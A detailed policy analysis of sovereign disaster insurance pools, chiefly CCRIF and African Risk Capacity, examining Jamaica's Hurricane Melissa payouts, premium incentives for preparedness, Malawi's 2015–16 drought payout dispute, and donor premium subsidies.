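The catastrophe bond worked much like a CCRIF policy. Investors had put up $150m, all of which went to Jamaica when the storm's central pressure fell below an agreed level.

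CCRIF paid quickly, but Jamaica's own reserves were available sooner, providing J$5.8bn for rescue work, clearing essential infrastructure and emergency supplies in the first 72 hours. The IDB's credit line, worth J$47.4bn, was designed to deliver money in 15 to 30 days, so CCRIF's cash came perhaps only a week or two before a much larger loan. Besides its speed, CCRIF's cash has the advantage that Jamaica does not have to repay it.

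Alexander concluded that Jamaica's financial arrangements had worked as designed but were too small for a storm like Melissa. She recommended buying as much additional CCRIF cover as the pool could provide. The World Bank's *When the storm hits cash is not a constraint* (2026) is more favourable about the same arrangements, but the Bank helped develop CCRIF and arranged the catastrophe bond.

#### Where the money went

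The public accounts of the recovery don't show how Jamaica spent CCRIF's J$14.5bn. In June 2026, the finance minister, Fayval Williams, broke down J$67bn in hurricane spending from all sources (Jamaica Observer, 2026). The largest item was a loan of about J$24bn to the Jamaica Public Service Company to restore the electricity grid. Another J$10bn went to a programme for damaged homes, J$7.5bn to road repairs and clearing debris, and J$4.6bn to the local government ministry. Tourism, water and agriculture received between J$3bn and J$3.4bn each.

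The electricity loan was controversial, but it shows why flexibility can be useful. Restoring power was an urgent national need after Melissa, and a plan for feeding or housing poor families would probably have left it out. The spending breakdown also shows how hard it is to tie money to a purpose. CCRIF's payout equalled about a fifth of this spending, so Jamaica could have satisfied almost any reasonable plan for the payout by relabelling things it was already paying for.

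Elizabeth Emmanuel, a CCRIF official, named reopening market stalls, run largely by women, at Border in western Jamaica as one use of the payout. The Office of the Prime Minister put the cost of rebuilding 51 kiosks and shops there at J$20m. Even if CCRIF's money paid for all of this, that would be about 0.14% of the payout.

Months after Hurricane Melissa, when many people still lacked shelter, members of the Jamaican public and the opposition asked how the government was managing the relief money as a whole, according to Irie FM's *Finance Minister Fayval Williams clarifies how relief funds following Hurricane Melissa were spent*. The minister had to explain the spending in public, which is some evidence that scrutiny at home can partly substitute for outside review. But the questions came after the storm, too late for a better plan to help.

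The budget timetable raises a similar concern. The Jamaica Observer (2025) reported on 3 December that the government had tabled a revised budget with J$29bn for the hurricane. That was almost three weeks after the date by which CCRIF had promised the rest of its cyclone payout. Ministries may have started work earlier with reserves or their existing budgets, so the gap does not prove that the cash sat unused. But ARC's founders worried about this kind of delay, and CCRIF's 14-day figure does not measure it.

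CCRIF's reporting form records what share of a payout the government spent within two months. If CCRIF published these figures for all its members, they would show how often fast payment led to fast spending. Its review of 2007–2018 contains no such figures.

Jamaica had also prepared for disasters, though CCRIF did not require it to have a plan. It passed a disaster management law in 2015 and published a policy in 2022 that matched different sources of money to disasters of different sizes. This supports the view that a government can prepare without its insurer's approval. But Alexander considers Jamaica's system relatively sophisticated for the region, and the World Bank had spent years helping to build it. Jamaica's experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a government that has prepared much less receives the same cash.

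### Do governments prefer cover without conditions?

CCRIF's growth seems to show that finance ministries like cover they control. It had 40 members by September 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner. Members were buying $1.44bn of cover in September 2025, almost three times the first year's total, and the figure has since risen to $1.8bn. CCRIF had paid out $483m by July 2026, and 45% of that was for events in 2024 and 2025.

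Much of the recent growth in membership comes from companies. In July 2026, CCRIF's 39 members included six electricity companies, nine water companies and a tourist attraction. The number of member governments rose from 16 at the start to 22 at the time of the 2007–2018 review and 23 in 2026. The increase in cover is better evidence of satisfaction than membership growth, because it shows that existing members want more of the product. Jamaica, for example, renewed its policies after Melissa even though cover had become more expensive.

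Governments had other reasons to buy. CCRIF's cover is cheaper than what they could get alone, and donors have helped with the cost. For instance, the World Bank's 2021 grant of $11m could pay for reinsurance, payouts and some countries' joining fees. Severe storms probably increased demand too. The growth therefore does not show how many governments would leave if CCRIF asked for a plan.

The fisheries policy is a small piece of evidence that some governments will accept a limited planning task if the benefit is clear. Despite the list it requires, the policy spread from two countries in 2024/25 to eight members by September 2026. However, the two original policies cost only about $0.2m in total, so governments were not risking much.

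### The Pacific and Southeast Asian pools

The Pacific Catastrophe Risk Insurance Company also sells parametric cover to governments. It paid the Cook Islands $460,000 after Cyclone Xavier (Willard 2026, *PCRIC makes $460,000 parametric payout to Cook Islands after Cyclone Xavier*). The payout does not show whether the government first needed an approved plan.

Where this pool and the one in Southeast Asia fall between CCRIF and ARC depends on whether each examines a government's intentions before selling cover, before releasing money, or only afterwards. Without their policy terms, we can't use either pool as evidence for or against requiring a plan.

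## The case for rewarding preparedness through lower premiums

A pool could also charge a state less if it lowered its risk, and let states that did nothing keep their cover at the full price. The Financial Protection Forum, a site on disaster finance, claims that pools in general encourage governments to invest in reducing climate and disaster risk because they put a price on it. The idea suits sovereign states, since nobody has to approve a plan and no country loses its insurance for failing to write one. However, the existing pools' prices respond slowly to prevention and hardly at all to readiness, and an ordinary discount is small next to the cost of serious preparation.

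### How the pools set their premiums

CCRIF prices a policy from the terms the government chooses and the country's own risk profile. It simulates 1,000 years of hurricanes and 10,000 years of earthquakes to estimate how often and how much the policy would pay. Grenada and St Vincent lie south of the main hurricane belt, so they pay less than Antigua and Barbuda for the same terms and similar assets. No member subsidises another's premium, according to CCRIF (2015).

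Premiums depend heavily on a policy's terms. In 2024/25, Caribbean governments paid $33.7m for $935m of cyclone and earthquake cover, or 3.6 cents per dollar, according to *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates*. They paid 12.8 cents per dollar for rainfall cover. Rainfall policies generally pay out more often. In 2014/15, members set their attachment points at a five-year return period for rain and at 10 to 30 years for cyclones. A government can therefore cut its premium immediately by choosing a higher attachment point, without making anyone safer, so a low premium is not a sign of good preparation.

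African Risk Capacity (ARC) starts from the modelled cost of drought relief when it sets premiums. In 2021 it expected to pay out $22m. Its insurance company spent about $4.1m on running costs, which Oxford Policy Management put at 14% of premiums. That implies premiums of about $29m, so expected payouts made up about three-quarters of what states and their donors paid. If a member cut its expected payouts by 20% and the other costs stayed the same, its premium would fall by about 15%. According to a review of disaster insurance published by the UK government, reducing risk lowers only the risk-based part of a premium, and poorer countries may have more to gain from cutting the rest, such as administration and reinsurance.

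Premiums also change for reasons unrelated to a member's own efforts. CCRIF's *Renewal Strategy for Policy Year 2025/26* announced a 10% rise for cyclone and earthquake policies to cover more expensive reinsurance, and new satellite rainfall data changed some members' risk profiles. A government that had earned a 10% cut through prevention would have paid only 1% less after the rise. CCRIF also charges members that want to restore their cover after a payout. In its example, a government that has received $5m pays $322,000. The charge depends on the size of the payout, the time of year and market prices, not on how well the government coped with the storm.

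A government cannot easily tell from its premium whether stronger buildings at home have helped if a storm in another country can also raise it. Grenada, for example, paid $1,827,718 for its four types of cover in 2025/26, according to WEE FM's *Grenada Renews Disaster Risk Insurance With CCRIF SPC*. The premium then rose. In NCB Capital Markets' *Grenada Invests Millions in Disaster Protection*, Mike Sylvester, a senior finance ministry official, attributed the increase to recent disasters, naming Hurricane Beryl in Grenada and Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica.

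### What the model can and cannot register

Stronger buildings could lower a country's CCRIF premium through two parts of the risk model. The exposure data describe a country's assets, including their location, construction type and replacement cost. The vulnerability functions estimate how much damage each type suffers at a given wind speed or level of shaking. CCRIF says its earthquake modellers considered building codes and construction practices, and used different damage curves for concrete buildings of different quality. If a country replaced wooden houses with reinforced concrete, or enforced a stricter code, its modelled losses could fall.

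Premiums would not fall soon after a country strengthened its buildings. The model behind CCRIF's cyclone and earthquake policies from 2019/20 to 2022/23 used data up to 2017, and CCRIF planned to introduce an updated version for 2023/24 (CCRIF, 2023). Strengthening a school in 2018 would therefore have taken about five years to affect the premium, if it did at all.

The data are also coarse. Away from the coast, the model divides a country into squares about one kilometre wide and fills many of them using proxies such as census figures, night-time lights and satellite images. A satellite image does not show whether a roof has hurricane straps. CCRIF could ask governments for better records, but a government that reported its own improvements to get a discount would have a conflict of interest. CCRIF already takes its storm and earthquake measurements from US agencies, partly because reinsurers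 might not trust instruments run by the governments that stand to receive the payout. Someone independent would likewise have to inspect the buildings.

Insurance for individual buildings has less of this problem. Australia has a public pool, run by the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), that reinsures homes and small businesses against cyclones. Its governing law requires it to maintain incentives to reduce cyclone risk, according to ARPC's *CRP Premium Rate Assessment Report* (2022). ARPC's *Cyclone Reinsurance Pool Statistics Report March 2025* (2025) reports that the pool covers more than 3.2 million buildings and gives yearly discounts on home cover for protective measures at individual properties. But the same law also requires the pool to keep premiums as low as possible for owners at medium to high risk, which weakens the price signal where prevention would do the most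 good.

None of the pools' models measures how well a country responds to a disaster. CCRIF's model estimates physical damage, so an evacuation that saves hundreds of lives doesn't change the modelled loss. ARC's drought model comes closer because it estimates the cost of relief. In principle, a plan that delivered aid more cheaply could lower the model's cost per person, but this would reduce the payout as well as the premium. Delivering aid faster, which accounted for nearly all the benefit in Clarke and Hill's analysis, doesn't change an estimate that starts from rainfall.

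### Does parametric cover discourage prevention?

Moral hazard is the tendency of insured people to take less care because the insurer will bear part of the loss. If pools made governments careless, the pools would need to offer a discount for prevention just to offset that carelessness. Parametric cover mostly avoids this problem.

The hurricane policy described earlier pays 40% of the loss between $10m and $60m. If the government has strengthened its hospitals, a storm that would have caused $35m of damage might cause only $30m. A conventional policy on the same terms would then pay 40% of $20m, or $8m, instead of $10m. The government would avoid $5m of damage but lose $2m of insurance money, so it would keep only $3m of the benefit. Under a parametric policy, the modelled loss would still be $35m and the payout would still be $10m, so the government would keep the full $5m.

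CCRIF (2015) gives reduced moral hazard as a reason for choosing parametric cover, and the World Bank's report on sovereign catastrophe risk pools also lists it among the advantages. Even without a premium discount, an insured state has the same financial reason to prevent damage as an uninsured one. Some moral hazard may remain, since a government that expects a payout might save less in its own disaster fund or feel less urgency about training staff. Parametric cover also does nothing about the short political cycles that make governments neglect prevention.

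When modellers update their data to reflect better preparedness, a country's premium falls, but so do its payouts. This makes it harder to reward prevention through risk-based prices. Suppose an update that accounts for stronger hospitals reduces a country's average payout by $100,000 a year. If the pool charges $1.33 per dollar of expected payout, roughly ARC's ratio in 2021, the premium falls by $133,000, and the country is $33,000 a year better off than if the model had missed the improvement. If donors pay half of the premium, the country's own bill falls by only about $67,000, and the update leaves it about $33,000 a year worse off.

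Most of a risk-based price cut just refunds the state for cover it no longer has, and a state with a heavily subsidised premium has a reason not to disclose its improvements in preparedness. A pool that wants to reward preparedness has to offer a discount larger than the fall in risk justifies.

### How large the reward has to be

Let *c* be the cost of preparing and *b* the benefit that the state gets from it at home, such as lower damage and fewer deaths. Let *S* be the contingent reward, meaning whatever the pool gives the state only if it prepares. The state prepares if

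*b* + *S* ≥ *c*.

The reward is a selective incentive in Olson's sense. It changes the behaviour only of states whose own benefit from preparing, *b*, is less than the cost, *c*, but at least *c* − *S*, where *S* is the value of the reward. States with a higher benefit would prepare without the reward, and those with a lower benefit will not prepare even with it.

*S* depends on what a state loses by not preparing. If the pool offers a discount for preparedness, *S* is the discount rate times the premium. If the pool makes preparedness a condition of eligibility, an unprepared state loses the whole policy, so *S* is the value of the cover to the state minus the premium.

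Suppose the premium is $2m, which is close to what Grenada pays, and preparing costs $5m. A 20% discount gives *S* = $0.4m, so it moves only states whose own benefit lies between $4.6m and $5m. If the cover is worth $3m to each state, an eligibility condition gives *S* = $1m and moves states whose benefit is at least $4m. Four states would respond as follows:

| State's own benefit | No reward | 20% discount | Eligibility condition |
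|---|---|---|---|
| $5.5m | Prepares | Prepares | Prepares |
| $4.8m | Does not prepare | Prepares | Prepares |
| $4.2m | Does not prepare | Does not prepare, keeps cover | Prepares |
| $3.0m | Does not prepare | Does not prepare, keeps cover | Does not prepare, loses cover |

The discount costs the pool $0.8m and changes one state's behaviour, because half of the money goes to a state that would have prepared anyway. The condition changes the behaviour of two states and requires no discounts. But the pool loses the premium of the fourth state, which gains least from preparing, and that state faces the next disaster uninsured. People who care mainly about keeping every state covered can reasonably prefer the discount.

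The discount would have to be 50% to match the condition in this example, and 62% in the earlier example of ten states, where each state saved $0.84m by pooling and paid a premium of $1.36m. Few pools could afford discounts that large every year.

The discount looks more effective if preparing is a one-off cost and the discount continues each year. At 5% interest, $0.4m a year for ten years is worth about $3.1m today, enough to persuade any state that would itself gain at least $1.9m from preparing. The value of an eligibility condition grows in the same way. But a minister who looks only three years ahead would value the same discount at about $1.1m, and even a patient one would need to believe that the pool will keep offering it.

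A small discount can still make sense for cheap tasks. If updating a list of poor households costs $0.5m and the government values the update at $0.2m, a $0.4m discount is enough to persuade it to do the work, though not to rebuild its hospitals.

### The discounts CCRIF already gives

CCRIF has often cut its prices by more than 20%, but it has not used the cuts to reward preparedness. It reduced premiums by 10% in each of its first three years. UNDRR's *Caribbean islands earn hurricane insurance rebate* (2012) reported that all 16 members received a 25% rebate in 2012. CCRIF offered 25% off again the next year because it had made no payouts in 2012/13 and had a surplus. Members could also put part of their joining deposit towards the premium, and some cut the effective cost of their cover by up to 50%, according to Insurance Journal (2013).

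Donors paid for larger discounts during the COVID-19 pandemic. For 2020/21, the European Union offered each member country at least 26% off its total premium, or more cover for the same money. CCRIF added 5% off cyclone cover and 15% off any additional cyclone or earthquake cover (Searchlight, 2020). The World Bank's *Risk insurance builds climate and disaster resilience* (2022) explains that the discounts were meant to help governments with strained budgets keep their insurance.

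All of these discounts had an *S* of zero in the incentive condition, because a member did not have to prepare to get them. The rebates after quiet years rewarded good luck, and members got the 15% discount by buying a larger policy.

The discounts show that a pool can sometimes fund lower premiums. A 20% discount for every Caribbean government with cyclone and earthquake cover would have cost about $6.7m in 2024/25, an average of about $370,000 per government. CCRIF had reserves of $141m in May 2026. But surpluses disappear in bad years. CCRIF paid out a record $123m for 2024 and then raised premiums, so a discount funded from surpluses could end just after a disaster, when the reasons to prepare are freshest. Donor money is steadier, but only while donors stay interested.

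Some of the money would also go on extra insurance. Studies collected in the UK government's review found that a 10% fall in the price of crop insurance raised farmers' purchases by about 5.5% to 10%. Finance ministries may respond differently, but the EU's offer explicitly let them use the discount to buy more cover. Extra cover helps a pool whose members are badly underinsured, but money spent on it does not go towards stronger roofs or training for rescue teams.

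### The Community Rating System

The best-tested discount for government preparedness comes from flood insurance in the United States. The federal government insures homes through the National Flood Insurance Program, but a town or county must adopt minimum rules on building in flood-prone areas before its residents can buy this insurance. Since 1990, the program's Community Rating System has lowered premiums where the local government does more than this minimum.

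A community earns points for four kinds of work: informing the public, mapping and regulating flood-prone land, reducing flood damage, and preparing warnings and emergency responses. Every 500 points takes another 5% off residents' premiums, up to 45% for 4,500 points. If residents pay $2m a year in total, each step saves them $100,000. The points cover readiness as well as prevention, so the scheme can reward a warning system that a catastrophe model would leave out. But officials have to check and score the work, which brings back some of the outside review that using prices was supposed to avoid.

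In the early 2020s, about 1,500 of the roughly 22,000 communities in the flood programme took part. They held around 70% of its policies, because places with many policyholders have the most to gain from a percentage discount. The incentive condition predicts this, because *S* grows with the premium while much of the cost of running the scheme locally does not.

The discount rises in steps, which affects how much communities do. A town with 1,400 points needs only another 100 to earn the next 5%, but a town that has just passed 1,500 needs nearly 500 more, so it has a reason to stop. *Non-linear Incentives, Plan Design, and Flood Mitigation* (Zahran, Brody and colleagues, 2010) found that the steps influenced how Florida communities collected points. A pool could avoid the problem by increasing the discount with each point, but this would lead to more arguments over small differences in score.

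Flood insurance claims were about 40% lower in communities that took part in the scheme than in matched communities outside it, according to *Determining the Effects of the FEMA Community Rating System Program on Flood Losses in the United States* (Highfield and Brody, 2017). *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Local Mitigation Activities in Reducing Flood Losses* (Highfield and Brody, 2013) compared the different activities and found that keeping flood-prone land undeveloped and requiring houses to stand higher than the expected flood level were among those that reduced damage. A pool that copied the scheme would do well to give most of its points for measures like these and few for distributing leaflets.

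The 40% probably overstates the effect of the discount itself. Communities choose whether to join, and those that do tend to have more staff, more money and more experience of floods. Matching can allow for measurable differences, such as income and past flooding, but not for a mayor who takes floods seriously and so may both join the scheme and enforce the building code. Communities also earn points for things they were already doing, which may well reduce losses but were not caused by the discount. The studies also predate Risk Rating 2.0, which took full effect in April 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Risk Rating 2.0* (2022) calls it the biggest change to the way the programme calculates premiums.

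The scheme is weaker evidence for a regional pool because sovereign states differ from American towns. Federal law requires many homeowners with mortgages in high-risk areas to buy flood insurance, so they cannot easily avoid the premium that the discount reduces, but a government can leave CCRIF or ARC whenever it likes. The American discount also goes to thousands of voters, who may thank the mayor for it, whereas a pool's discount goes to a finance ministry and few citizens would notice.

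The flood programme also pays for the discounts partly by charging everyone else more. Members of a regional pool would probably not accept that, so the pool would need donor money or surpluses instead. Even the US programme does not rely on discounts alone. Almost all of the 22,000 communities accepted the minimum rules because their residents could not otherwise buy the insurance, while about 7% went on to earn a discount. The mortgage requirement makes the threat of losing access to insurance much stronger than any threat a regional pool could make, but these figures suggest making basic tasks a condition of coverage and offering discounts for more ambitious ones.

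## The case against insurance as the vehicle: cost, missed payouts and donor dependence

A plan requirement and a premium discount can work only if states want the insurance. In Africa, many governments have not wanted it enough to pay for it themselves. States were leaving African Risk Capacity (ARC) by 2017, and donors have since paid for most of the growth in its premium income. Some critics conclude that insurance was the wrong tool for poor countries. If they are right, the pool has little to bargain with, because a government that doesn't want the cover loses nothing by refusing to prepare the plan required to get it.

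### What the critics object to

*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, makes the fullest case against ARC. One objection is that it is unfair for Malawi to pay more for drought cover because its climate is dangerous, when it has done almost nothing to cause climate change. Reeves doesn't think donors would solve this by paying the premiums, since much of the money would end up with reinsurers. For 2015/16, ARC passed more than half of its $192m of drought risk on to them.

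Premiums also displace other spending. Malawi paid $4.7m for its 2015/16 policy, roughly 0.4% of government revenue. Officials told Reeves they would rather have spent the money on irrigation, weather stations, support for poor households or a contingency fund. Most of these would help even in a year without drought.

The strongest economic objection is that ARC insures droughts that happen too often. Up to 2017, all its policies covered events expected at least once every five years. Clarke and Hill warned against using insurance for losses this frequent and recommended a regular budget allocation instead. They found that if a dollar of expected payout costs $1.50 in premiums, a policy that pays out more often than about once in six years is worth less to the state than its premium. Reeves cites a later estimate of $2. Even at the $1.35 that Kramer and colleagues reported, a one-in-five-year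 policy is at best marginally worth buying.

The fairness objection is about who should pay, not whether insurance works. Reinsurers don't always profit. In ARC's first year, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal together paid $8m in premiums and received $26m in payouts. The objections about cost and missed payouts are harder to answer, and Malawi's experience is the main evidence for both.

### Malawi's drought of 2015–16

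Malawi bought its first ARC policy for the season that began in November 2015. The policy would pay if Africa RiskView, ARC's drought model, estimated relief costs above $58.6m, or about 1.39 million people affected. Malawi would then receive about 27% of the cost above that point, up to $30m.

The rains came late, and dry spells and unusual heat followed. According to e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017), the first report of the evaluation that Britain commissioned, the model estimated midway through the season that the drought would affect 4 million people. After several weeks of heavy rain, the estimate fell to about 20,000, far too few for a payout.

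The harvest failed anyway. In April 2016, the president declared an emergency, and members of the government's technical working group refused to sign ARC's end-of-season report. A government assessment in May, supported by UN agencies, found that 6.5 million people would need food aid, later raised to 6.7 million. The government put the cost of the response at $395m.

ARC then commissioned a study from a Malawian agricultural university. The model had assumed that farmers grew maize that ripens in 120–140 days, but many had planted varieties that take only 90–100. A three-week dry spell hit the faster maize while it was flowering, and it had no time to recover when the rain returned. The government's sensible preparations for drought probably contributed to the insurance failure. It had expected a dry El Niño year, so it had recommended fast-ripening maize and given free seed to about 1.8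 million people.

With the new crop in the model, the estimate rose to about 2 million people and the cost of relief to about $88.6m. That was $30m above the threshold, and the payout was 27% of the excess, or $8.1m. ARC announced it in November 2016. Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for drought after risk model is recalibrated* reported that ARC would release the money only after approving Malawi's spending plan. Malawi received the money in January 2017, about eight months after the harvest and no sooner than ordinary emergency aid usually arrives. The payout covered 2% of the cost of the response. The government spent part of it on pulses and on cash for poor households. It kept $4m for maize to refill the national grain reserve, and chose to buy in September 2017, although officials in several ministries said maize would be cheaper between June and August.

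e-Pact found the type of maize convincing as a major cause of the error but could not confirm that it explained all of it. The university's study had found poor yields from both kinds of maize, and the model did not account for the heat. Reeves adds that the model also left out rising food prices.

Reeves cites an ARC calculation that casts doubt even on the corrected model. If Malawi had bought a policy a year earlier, it would have received $15.6m for a season after which 2.8 million people needed food aid. That is almost twice as much money for a crisis less than half the size. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because ARC insures only the new drought and not the harm carried over from the last one. But families have already used up their stores by a second bad year, so that is when a government needs the money most.

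In its reply to ActionAid, African Risk Capacity (ARC) called the claim that its insurance had failed in Malawi "simply untrue". It argued that the model worked once it had accurate data, and that the index triggered the payout without any negotiation. The insurance company's members had unanimously approved the correction. The reply is a fair defence of ARC's good faith, but not of its product. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a result, so Malawi got its money only because the other members agreed to change the policy after the drought. A finance minister cannot budget for a payout that depends on that kind of agreement.

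Reeves calls the episode an economic loss for Malawi, even though the country received $3.4m more than it had paid. If Malawi had kept its $4.7m and spent it at harvest, it would have had less money, but eight months sooner. In Clarke and Hill's safety-net example, a dollar of early help is worth about four times as much to a poor household as a dollar of late help. So anyone who accepts ARC's argument for speed should probably accept Reeves's claim too, provided that the government would have saved the money and spent it promptly.

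Other countries have had similar trouble. According to the 2022 evaluation by Ward and colleagues, ARC made a goodwill payment of $2.4m to Mauritania in 2018. In 2021, rainfall data that did not match conditions in West Africa delayed payments to Mauritania and Niger by about six months. The Gambia, however, was short of money in 2019, so it raised its attachment point and then received nothing for a drought that brought neighbouring Senegal a very large payout.

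### Who joined and who left

By 2017, eight states had taken out policies in four annual pools. e-Pact put the total cost at about $55m, while the later figures from Ward and colleagues add up to $62m for the same pools:

| Season | Governments insured | Premiums paid by states ($m) | Premiums paid by donors ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 4 | 17.0 | 0 |
| 2015/16 | 7 | 24.8 | 0 |
| 2016/17 | 6 | 11.3 | 0 |
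| 2017/18 | 5 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 2018/19 | 3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 2019/20 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 2020/21 | 9 | 4.4 | 16.3 |
| 2021/22 | 11 | 8.2 | 22.2 |

The donors' column includes policies for aid agencies as well as help for governments.

Kenya and Malawi both left ARC after 2015/16. Kenya had been paying $9m a year and Malawi $4.7m, so their departure explains almost all of the fall in premiums the following season. Kenya had paid $18m over two years without receiving a payout. Officials there also mentioned distrust of the model, an approaching election and other demands on the budget. Malawi had to set its 2016/17 budget before it knew whether ARC would pay for the drought.

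Three-quarters of the African officials e-Pact surveyed thought ARC's premiums were expensive compared with alternatives such as humanitarian aid or World Bank credit, but people in the reinsurance industry thought ARC had obtained very low prices. Both could be right. Kenya's premium was 30% of its maximum payout. That may be a fair price for insuring against frequent droughts, but it makes the policy look like a savings account that the government might never be allowed to use.

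Long waits for a payout are also normal. A policy that pays once in five years on average has a 51% chance of paying nothing in its first three years. Politicians therefore prefer policies that pay often, but these cost the most. A one-in-ten-year policy would be cheaper, but the chance of no payout in the first three years rises to 73%. An early payout seems to help keep countries in. Senegal and Mauritania each received one in their first year and stayed for all four pools. But it isn't essential, since The Gambia and Mali renewed twice without one.

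Some people in Kenya and Malawi told e-Pact that their countries might rejoin if a drought looked likely. Insurers call this adverse selection. If states buy cover only when they expect to claim, the pool loses the premiums from good years and has to charge more in bad ones, which drives away members who would otherwise have stayed.

States paid their own premiums until 2019, so the membership figures up to then are reasonable evidence of what governments thought the cover was worth. They suggest that most governments did not think it was worth the price, though the figures probably understate demand. ARC told e-Pact that Niger would have bought a policy but could not find the money, and Malawi left mainly out of frustration over one payout.

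### Donors take over the premiums

ARC once saw help with premiums as a threat to its sustainability. By 2017 it considered such help necessary for its survival, according to e-Pact's companion review of the organisation. Some states had expected help from the start. Malawian officials told Reeves they had entered talks with ARC believing the World Bank would pay.

Donors began funding premiums in 2019. They subsidised governments' premiums and paid for aid agencies' policies under a scheme called ARC Replica. The evaluators' briefing, African Risk Capacity's *Prospects for sustainable disaster insurance provision in Africa*, attributes the pool's growth since then largely to this support. It counts 13 member countries in 2021/22, but that seems to include Burkina Faso and Mali, where only aid agencies held policies.

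The timing complicates this explanation. The number of insured governments tripled and states' own payments rose in 2019/20, when 91% of the donors' money went to aid agencies and only about $0.7m to governments. In 2020/21, subsidies to governments rose to about $10.6m, but the number of insured governments stayed at nine and their own payments fell by almost half. The subsidies may have replaced money that states would otherwise have spent, or they may have kept states in the pool while COVID-19 strained their budgets. Either way, states were paying no more of their own money in 2021/22 than in 2019/20.

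ARC is still trying to attract governments. Its insurance company had its highest premium earnings to date in 2025, but it also sells other kinds of cover, so this does not mean that governments are paying more. Reinsurance News reported that wider participation in the sovereign pool remained a priority. The African Development Bank has since given ARC $6m, partly to bring in more states and arrange premium support, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Approves $6 Million Grant to Strengthen Disaster Risk Management*. Even Malawi had rejoined the pool by 2020/21, and Capacity4dev, a European Commission site, lists Germany's development bank as a source of premium support there.

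#### The African Development Bank's programme

The main subsidy scheme is the African Development Bank's Africa Disaster Risk Financing Programme. It was designed to pay about half of a state's premiums over five years and to help the government write a national strategy for financing disasters. The money comes from the Bank's fund for low-income countries and from a trust fund whose donors include Canada, Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. The programme now operates in 18 countries.

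States must pay part of the premium. This forces the finance ministry to budget for the insurance, and it should discourage governments that would take a policy only because it was free. In its guide to premium support, ARC expects states to pay a growing share until they cover the full cost.

Madagascar is the programme's latest success. Two cyclones, Fytia and Gezani, hit the country in February 2026, killing more than 70 people and displacing about 67,000. Within weeks, the government received $5.6m from ARC, including $4.87m for Gezani and $770,000 for Fytia, according to the Bank in allAfrica's *When Climate Shocks in Hit Hardest, African Development Bank Climate Risk Insurance* (2026). The Bank had helped pay the premiums. Madagascar has received about $13m in payouts over five years with the programme's support.

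Madagascar also seems to want more insurance. In 2023 it committed to paying the premium for its cyclone policy, according to Garowe Online's *AU member states urged to ratify Africa Risk Capacity (ARC) Treaty*. In January 2026 it became the first country to buy ARC's new flood cover (Musselwhite 2026, *Madagascar first African country to adopt sovereign parametric flood product*). Madagascar has received several payouts, which gives it good reason to stay. But because the Bank still helps pay for the cover, it is unclear how much Madagascar would buy at full price.

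### Does a subsidy weaken the incentive to prepare?

The main danger of subsidies for ARC is that cheap premiums encourage governments to keep insuring frequent droughts. e-Pact recommended that ARC instead use subsidies to move states towards covering rarer and more severe ones. Some argue that subsidies also weaken the price signal, but that matters little for ARC because its drought premiums hardly respond to preparation.

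Another view is that a subsidy makes an approved plan more valuable, because ARC sells policies only to states that have one. In the earlier example, the cover was worth $3m to a state and cost $2m, so the state gained $1m by getting a plan approved. If donors pay half of the premium, the gain rises to $2m. The state that valued preparation at $3m, and refused to spend $5m on it, would now just be willing to prepare, since the two benefits together equal the cost.

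The second view is better in principle, but subsidies seem to have had only a modest effect on planning. Fourteen states had contingency plans in 2017, and 19 had valid ones in 2021, after two years of large subsidies. In 2021, 17 states held a Certificate of Good Standing, but only 11 governments bought cover for 2021/22. Subsidies probably did more to get states that already had plans to buy insurance than to persuade others to start planning.

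Premium subsidies are also an expensive way to get plans. ARC was spending about $5.5m a year to help states with modelling, planning and related skills, while donors paid $22.2m in premiums for 2021/22, about $13.8m of it for governments. Donors who wanted only the plans could pay for the planning directly, so the subsidies make more sense for donors who also want the insurance.

Some donors lost confidence in the ARC Agency, which trains officials and approves the plans, and moved their money into subsidising premiums. The Agency faced a funding gap of $68m over five years. A subsidised policy rewards planning only if someone can check the plans, so donors who fund premiums but not the Agency may weaken the checks that make their subsidy useful.

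### How expected aid reduces demand

Governments may also decline insurance because they expect donors to help after a disaster. Suppose a policy costs $2.7m a year and pays $10m once in five years. The government values each dollar of early payout at $2 and each dollar of later aid at $1. Without any aid, the policy is worth $4m a year, so the government buys it. But suppose donors would send the government $8m less after a disaster if it were insured. The policy is then worth $2.4m a year, less than it costs. The government would not buy the policy if having it reduced aid by more than $6.5m per disaster.

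If donors subsidise half of the premium, the government's share falls to $1.35m and the policy is once again worth buying. Premium subsidies may therefore partly correct a problem that donors cause by being generous after disasters.

The evidence that this happens is thin. e-Pact found signs that officials in Mauritania relied on their ARC policy and existing aid programmes, and made less effort to raise other money. In Malawi, the payout was too small to make a difference, and the government still secured other aid. Interviewees in e-Pact's organisational review complained that donors' contingency funds and World Bank credit compete with ARC, which suggests that governments compare them. But aid is not a perfect substitute for insurance. Officials whose countries had bought drought policies told Ward and colleagues that they valued faster, more certain money and a response led by their own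 government rather than by outsiders.

ARC Replica could strengthen the effect. At first, an aid agency could buy a policy only if the government had one too, which gave the government a reason to join. ARC later dropped that rule, and the World Food Programme now buys some policies where the government has none. WFP's *Macro-level Disaster Risk Financing for vulnerable communities and countries* calls these particularly valuable in fragile or underinsured places. They help people whose government won't or can't buy insurance, but they also allow a government to refuse to plan and still have some of its people covered.

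### Reserves, credit and grants

A government can save for disasters itself. A reserve fund works for any kind of emergency, has no basis risk, and keeps its money if nothing happens. But it may be too small when a disaster strikes. If Malawi had saved its $4.7m premium every year, it would have needed more than six years to reach the $30m maximum of its African Risk Capacity (ARC) policy, and the fund would have been nearly empty if a drought had come early. In its reply to ActionAid, ARC added that governments with large deficits cannot realistically keep money in reserve.

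Contingent credit is a loan that a government arranges in advance and draws on after a disaster. It can provide far more money than a new reserve fund, and the government does not pay a large premium in years without a disaster. But it has to repay the loan, often while its economy is still recovering. This is a serious drawback for a country like Malawi, whose foreign debt payments in 2016 were already expected to take more than 18% of government revenue.

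Grants cost the recipient nothing, and Reeves prefers them on grounds of justice. He proposes that rich countries make predictable contributions to a global mechanism for social protection and early response. Such grants could arrive as quickly as insurance payouts if donors agreed on the amounts and triggers beforehand. Otherwise, countries would again depend on the slow appeals that ARC was meant to replace.

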